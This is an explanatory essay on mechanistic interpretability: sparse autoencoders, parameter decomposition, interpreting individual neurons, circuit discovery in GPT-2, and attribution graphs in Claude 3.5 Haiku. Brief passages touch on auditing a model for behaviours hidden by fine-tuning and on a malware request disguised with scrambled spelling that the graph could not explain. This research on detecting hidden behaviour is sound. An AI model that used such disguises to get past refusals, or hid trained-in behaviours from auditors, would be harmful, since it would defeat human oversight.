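An SAE doesn't fully reconstruct a model's activations, and the missing part can matter a lot for the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs used fewer than 300 features per token on average and left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

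Larger dictionaries help, though with diminishing returns. About 65% of the entries in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

The features also depend on the dictionary's size. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* presents this as an advantage, because changing the size lets researchers view the model at coarser or finer resolution. In the one-layer model, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, including separate features for the letters and the digits. Neither dictionary is wrong, so it isn't clear that the model has a definite list of features to discover.

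A related problem, feature absorption, is harder to defend. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may stay off for "short" because the dictionary has a separate entry for that word. The penalty favors this. Suppose a word needs two features of strength 1 at right angles. Using both adds 2 to the penalty, but a single merged entry pointing along their sum adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The general feature then has exceptions missing from its label, so a user who relies on the label will be wrong about those words.

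Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. If an SAE's dictionary recorded the model's own parts, the SAE's starting weights shouldn't matter this much.

SAEs could still be useful despite this, so Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that hadn't appeared in training (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half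 the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others.

That is only one task, and it favoured the probe because somebody already knew what to look for and had labels. The stronger argument for SAEs was always that they could discover properties nobody had labelled. But a dictionary of the model's real units should contain something close to "harmful request", and the experiment suggests that this one didn't. SAEs have also done badly at controlling a model's behaviour. On *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, even simple baselines beat them. Researchers haven't abandoned SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists them for models as recent as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

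### Dividing the weights instead

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but not the weights that computed them. Someone who understood every feature would still need to explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Transcoders try to address this by approximating an MLP's computation instead of its activations. Parameter decomposition takes the more radical approach of dividing the weights themselves.

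A small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the input is $(1, 1)$, the last matrix outputs zero, so we could delete it without changing the result. If the input is $(1, -1)$, the same is true of the other matrix. If the layer only ever receives these two kinds of input, the original matrix has two separate jobs, and this way of splitting it shows them. If we split it into rows or columns instead, every input would use both pieces.

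Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. They write all of a network's weights as a sum of components and train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. To enforce the second condition, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, runs the network again with only the few that contributed most, and penalises any change in the output.

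This was expensive and very sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced it later that year with stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction. A small extra network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of piece $c$ for input $x$, from 0 to 1. The method then runs the model with masked weights:

$$W_{\text{masked}}(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

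Each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while a piece with an importance of 0 gets a random multiplier, and the output must stay the same whatever that multiplier is. Training keeps total importance low while holding the output steady. This test is stricter than ablating one component at a time because the pieces labelled unimportant must be removable in many random combinations, which makes it harder to overlook a backup component.

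Both methods recovered the mechanisms of toy networks that researchers already understood, including one that compresses five inputs into two numbers, much like the five concepts above. The components add up to the original weights, so nothing can go missing the way it does in an SAE's reconstruction. But the division still depends on how the method defines simplicity, and somebody has to work out what each component does.

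Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since applied a successor called VPD to a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites its finding that fewer MLP pieces stayed in use than there were MLP neurons. If MLPs packed many more mechanisms than neurons into their weights, one would expect more pieces than neurons. But this count comes from only one method, which might have merged separate mechanisms.

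Linsefors argues more broadly that a network would benefit much more from compressing the residual stream than from compressing its MLPs. The layer sizes in Llama-3.1-8B support this. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, or 3.5 for every dimension of the residual stream, but all 32 layers write to the same 4,096 dimensions, so the whole network has 112 neurons per dimension. On this view, superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. So a network can have overlapping directions in its residual stream and still have fairly clean neurons.

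### The 2026 case for neurons

Neurons avoid several of the SAE's problems. They need no second network, so they don't change with its size or starting weights, and using all of them leaves no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 of them were enough to account for a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement benchmark. This left the old objection that nobody could say what a neuron means.

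Part of the answer is a change in what to count. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When the gate reading is strongly negative, SiLU is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate reading is strongly positive, the sign of the activation depends on the other reading, so the neuron adds a multiple of either its output vector or the opposite vector. These can have different jobs, so Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

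Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the period, and people might disagree about whether these are the same job. The tools can also make one job look like several. One tool used only the preceding text as context, so it reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

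The essay's main claim is that a neuron comes to detect several things because it adds new ones during training, each related to the last. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Superposition instead predicts that the grouping should be arbitrary, because a network groups things that don't interfere with each other. In one example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata thinks even the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

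If this is right, a researcher can recover the history behind a strange list of triggers, but that history is of limited help in predicting the model. A person told that a neuron detects "iy" would never guess "do it yourself", and it is easy to invent an explanation after seeing both triggers. Supporting the claim requires descriptions that predict activations on text that wasn't used to write them.

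### Silencing neurons and testing their labels

Cammarata's colleagues published such tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

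Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss started at 2.00, a rise of 2.9% takes it to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. The same rise would also occur if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the right token became about 330 times less probable on the remaining 1%, so a small average rise doesn't rule out severe damage to the model's predictions in rare cases.

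Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones used it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and other models had to use it in several ways:

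- Given a passage, a judge predicted whether the neuron would fire, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulator predicted the activation at each token where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- Models wrote new texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

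The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 1,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 50, so only one flag in six would be right. Telling passages about Colorado from random text is also much easier than telling which passages about Colorado activate the neuron. The simulation result is more impressive because it requires predicting strength as well as topic and measures the consequences inside the model. But it covers the strongest activations, where Tigges and colleagues themselves found neurons easiest to describe.

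### One word for two subjects

Another way to make sense of polysemantic neurons is to look at what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the author of a Gospel. The connection is visible in the neuron's output, which promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

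The example comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which was written in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' output vectors into words with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

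This 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata asked how many jobs a neuron has across all the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap asked whether it does two unrelated things on a single occasion. Doing only one thing on each occasion is much easier than having only one job across all texts. The John neuron passes their test, but a user still needs the rest of the context to know which John the text is about.

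*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had the same weakness in Google DeepMind's test. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. Their advantage is that they need no labels or training.

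### Does the result hold for other models and texts?

The essay spread widely in October, and some well-known researchers were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

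Both men were responding before the November studies, which address the criticism that this was a hunch fairly well but leave the other objections unanswered. Cammarata accepts that the result isn't a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If the model often uses a pattern over fifty neurons as a unit, accurate labels for all fifty neurons could still leave out what the pattern means.

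The choice of text is another weak point. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour, so results on familiar text are weak evidence about the cases that matter. The post proposes testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns a model can learn only from the prompt. The percentages above could be accurate for ordinary documents but much too optimistic for these inputs, though nobody has yet shown that the descriptions fail on them.

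*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) supports a further objection with measurements of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model needed to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

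| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading the 286,000 labels for one token would take nearly 400 hours at five seconds per label. A particular question needs far fewer, judging by Arora and colleagues' 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement. Still, if the aim is an account that a person can take in, the count matters rather than the share, and the count is rising.

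inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has one expert that is always on, which they left untouched. Including it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A fairer procedure that ranks all the neurons together needs 12% to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, and the correction is much less damaging than the trend with size.

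In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective when inneratom-ai tested them only on the tokens that the router had sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens instead. Much of this apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not apply there.

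### A full list of names

Even if these problems were solved and every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had an accurate label, the labels would cover the MLPs but not attention. We could use them to identify a neuron that promotes "Rome" at the last word of the Colosseum sentence and still not know how information about the Colosseum reached that word.

The labels also wouldn't show which neurons depend on which. Two neighbouring layers of this model have about 205 million pairs of neurons between them, and a later layer can read from every earlier one. The labels wouldn't show how effects combine either. A sentiment model might have one neuron accurately labelled "negation" and another accurately labelled "negative word", whether or not it interprets "not bad" correctly. To find out whether it does, researchers have to follow what later components do when both neurons are active.

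## How do the parts of a model combine to produce an output?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. It can include attention heads as well as neurons, so it can show how information about one word reaches another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

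### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In this sentence John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice and output the one that remains.

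To see whether the model does something like this, they traced its computation backwards from the output. Their main tool, path patching, measures how much one head affects a later part of the model without going through other heads:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Choose a head to test. Give it its output from the three-name run and hold every other head at its output from the original run.
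3. Record what this change delivers to a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the input of a later head.
4. Run the original sentence again, changing only what the receiver gets, and see how far the logit difference falls.

The three-name sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the swap mainly removes information about which name to choose.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits, and three of them strongly favoured the right name. At the last word, these name mover heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. They copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues computed each head's output as if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with below 20% for an average head.

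Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention is computed by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four earlier heads, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. These heads get their information from still earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

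S-inhibition heads pass on both a name to avoid and a position to avoid. To separate these signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where one or both were wrong. The results were close to

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. So the model does cross out the repeated name, but mostly by passing along a pointer to where the name first appeared.

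| Class of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signals the same repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carries the signal to the last word and turns the name movers away from "John" |
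| Name mover | 3 | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copies names, and takes over if the name movers stop working |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position. The circuit also doesn't cover what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

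### Heads that compensate for other heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they disabled all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because of self-repair, in which other heads started to supply the right name and the negative name movers worked against it less.

Path patching found the name movers because it keeps the other heads' outputs fixed, so those heads can't compensate. Someone who had only disabled the name movers and watched the model's output would have concluded that they barely mattered.

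### Three scores for a circuit

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still omit components that the model would use if others failed. Wang and colleagues therefore defined three scores. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference. To compute $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences from the same template.

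A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. This value was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness asks whether the two still match when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough for the task. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both, the circuit has nothing left while the model works as before, and the gap is large.

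Minimality asks whether every component is needed in some situation. For each component $v$ there should be a set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for subsets with large gaps, adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest test of completeness. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, so it isn't clear what the circuit is missing. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the logit difference.

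Faithfulness was the least informative score. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, but tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With the extra sentence "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their analysis doesn't cover.

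### The score depends on the method of removal

The 87% figure depends on both what is in the circuit and how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated it with small changes to the procedure.

| Change | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
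| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Remove heads at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

A score over 100% means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the whole model's. Arithmetic explains the last row. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 0.7. Both total 4.1, so the score computed from the totals is 100%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 85% and 700%, which average to about 390%.

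Some of this variation is legitimate, because different methods test different things. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name is due. Miller and colleagues tested this on two tiny transformers with known programs. Three automated methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuits, but they recovered them perfectly once the reference circuits were based on the same kind of removal as the search.

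Even with a single method, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. This variation is harder to excuse because it means the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences it is supposed to explain.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of expert work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. One of their tests used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm works like this:

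1. Collect prompts that show the behaviour and matching prompts that don't. For this task, the matching prompts favour no particular number.
2. Represent the model as a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes. Because every component adds to the residual stream, each has a connection to every later one.
3. Start at the output. For each incoming connection, replace what it carries with the value from the matching prompt.
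4. If the model's predictions barely change, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it.
5. Move back to earlier nodes and repeat until every node has had its turn.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current graph and $H'$ the graph without one more connection, the algorithm deletes that connection when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The user chooses the threshold $\tau$. On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

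Conmy and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the choice of matching prompts and fails in some settings. The order of the tests can also matter. If two connections do the same job, deleting the first one tested changes nothing, so the algorithm removes it and keeps the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, for the same reason that backup heads are easy to miss.

ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching, which Barez and colleagues describe, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

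$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what component $i$ sends to component $j$, and $m$ is the measure of performance. The method assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, so it can miss connections that matter only past some threshold or in combination with others. Another approach uses gradient descent to learn which connections are unnecessary. It usually finds smaller circuits, but they can depend on the settings and randomness of that training.

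All of these methods produce a wiring diagram, and somebody still has to work out what each part does. Language models could help, but the Mary and John circuit is now a poor test of whether they can, because an AI agent that "discovers" it may be remembering what it read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit by referring to published work. GPT-5 attributes that work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research. It also says the S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of "John", but they redirect attention.

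### Replacing the MLPs with something easier to read

Whole heads and MLPs are coarse units, because each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead traces computations through millions of sparse features. These features come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

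In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

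Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, but a replacement model that disagrees with the original this often can't be trusted to explain it.

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate, corrected replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones, and fix the attention weights and the rescaling of vectors at the values they had on that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that its mechanism is right.

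What the correction buys is simple arithmetic. With those values fixed, the direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight for that prompt. Adding up all the effects arriving at a feature gives its input before the threshold. The features, error nodes, input tokens and possible outputs, along with the effects between them, form an attribution graph. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had earlier inserted sparse autoencoders and transcoders into GPT-2 small for a similar purpose, which made it possible to calculate each node's effect without a linear approximation.

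Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute sizes of the effects, scale them so that those arriving at each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $N$. The total influence along paths of every length is then

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

and they keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. They also report a completeness score, which is different from Wang and colleagues' score of the same name. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that the graph still shows. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and the default setting gave 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Finally, a person groups features that play similar roles, such as several that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

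### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows the model both working out that Dallas is in Texas before recalling the state's capital and using a memorised link between the two cities. In the first route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The second route runs more directly from Dallas to the answer.

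To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the group for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is the strongest evidence because few kinds of damage would make the model say "Sacramento", while almost any damage can stop it from saying "Austin".

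The researchers used the same approach to study rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break. When the researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

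Some of the checks are weaker than they look because the procedure keeps early activations fixed, so certain effects on other features match the graph automatically. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. They treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

A broader test compared how the corrected replacement and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

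### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanism even in those.

The largest gap in the graphs is attention. They show what information a head moves but not why it attended to a particular position, because the method takes the attention weights as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified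 1945 as correct.

An attribution graph of the Mary and John circuit would also leave out why the name movers attend to "Mary". Most of what Wang and colleagues discovered concerns that question, so their older, coarser method explains more in this respect.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To find out why the model invents facts about someone, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues identified these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works if researchers already suspect what to compare.

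Error nodes are mainly a problem for unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers often care most about inputs like this one, but the transcoder was trained on few of them.

### Newer circuits, including circuits of neurons

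Anthropic released a library for making these graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

In November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce built circuits from the model's own MLP neurons. This method needs no transcoder, so it leaves no error nodes. They found the subject-verb agreement circuit of about 100 neurons, and also traced how the model answers questions like the one about Dallas. Small groups of neurons handled steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

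Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoder features on all their measures. They kept every neuron whose activation exceeded a threshold, whereas Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate which neurons affected the output. A very active neuron can be irrelevant to the question, so this difference in method may explain much of the disagreement. Using neurons doesn't by itself explain why attention heads attend where they do.

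Changing the model can make attention easier to follow. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and the attribution graphs had fewer components between one feature and the next. However, these simpler graphs describe the fine-tuned model, which may not work in quite the same way as the original.

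### From single prompts to a general account

An attribution graph explains one token of one answer. The Mary and John circuit covers 15 prompt templates, and it was unclear what happened even when "Mary" appeared twice. A general account would have to combine many such explanations. The simplest approach is to make graphs for thousands of prompts and look for parts that recur.

The same step often involves different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A person can see that the three graphs describe roughly the same mechanism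 only after grouping the features by hand.

Another approach is to compute the connections between features directly from the weights, which makes them the same for every prompt. For the cross-layer transcoder, the direct weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is the dot product of the vector $i$ writes to the residual stream and the vector $j$ uses to read from it. But millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap by chance, and features that are never active together can have large weights between them.

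Ameisen and colleagues filter out these accidents by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But if feature $i$ always switches feature $j$ off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives zero however important the connection is. The "can't answer" features depend on roughly this kind of connection.

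These weights can still add information to a feature's label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to green things and promote words for green. When the model answered a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly connects to features for writing colours as numeric codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

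In a small test with ten groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed which feature in each group would affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only example texts, 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections, and 0.355 when it saw the words each feature promotes as well. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, but they suggest that labels based on example texts are a poor guide to what a feature does.

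The most convincing general circuit so far is for adding two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot which problems activate each feature. For 36 + 59, one set of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum as near 92, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers kept only features active on at least ten problems, most of the connections between those features made sense, and the features formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

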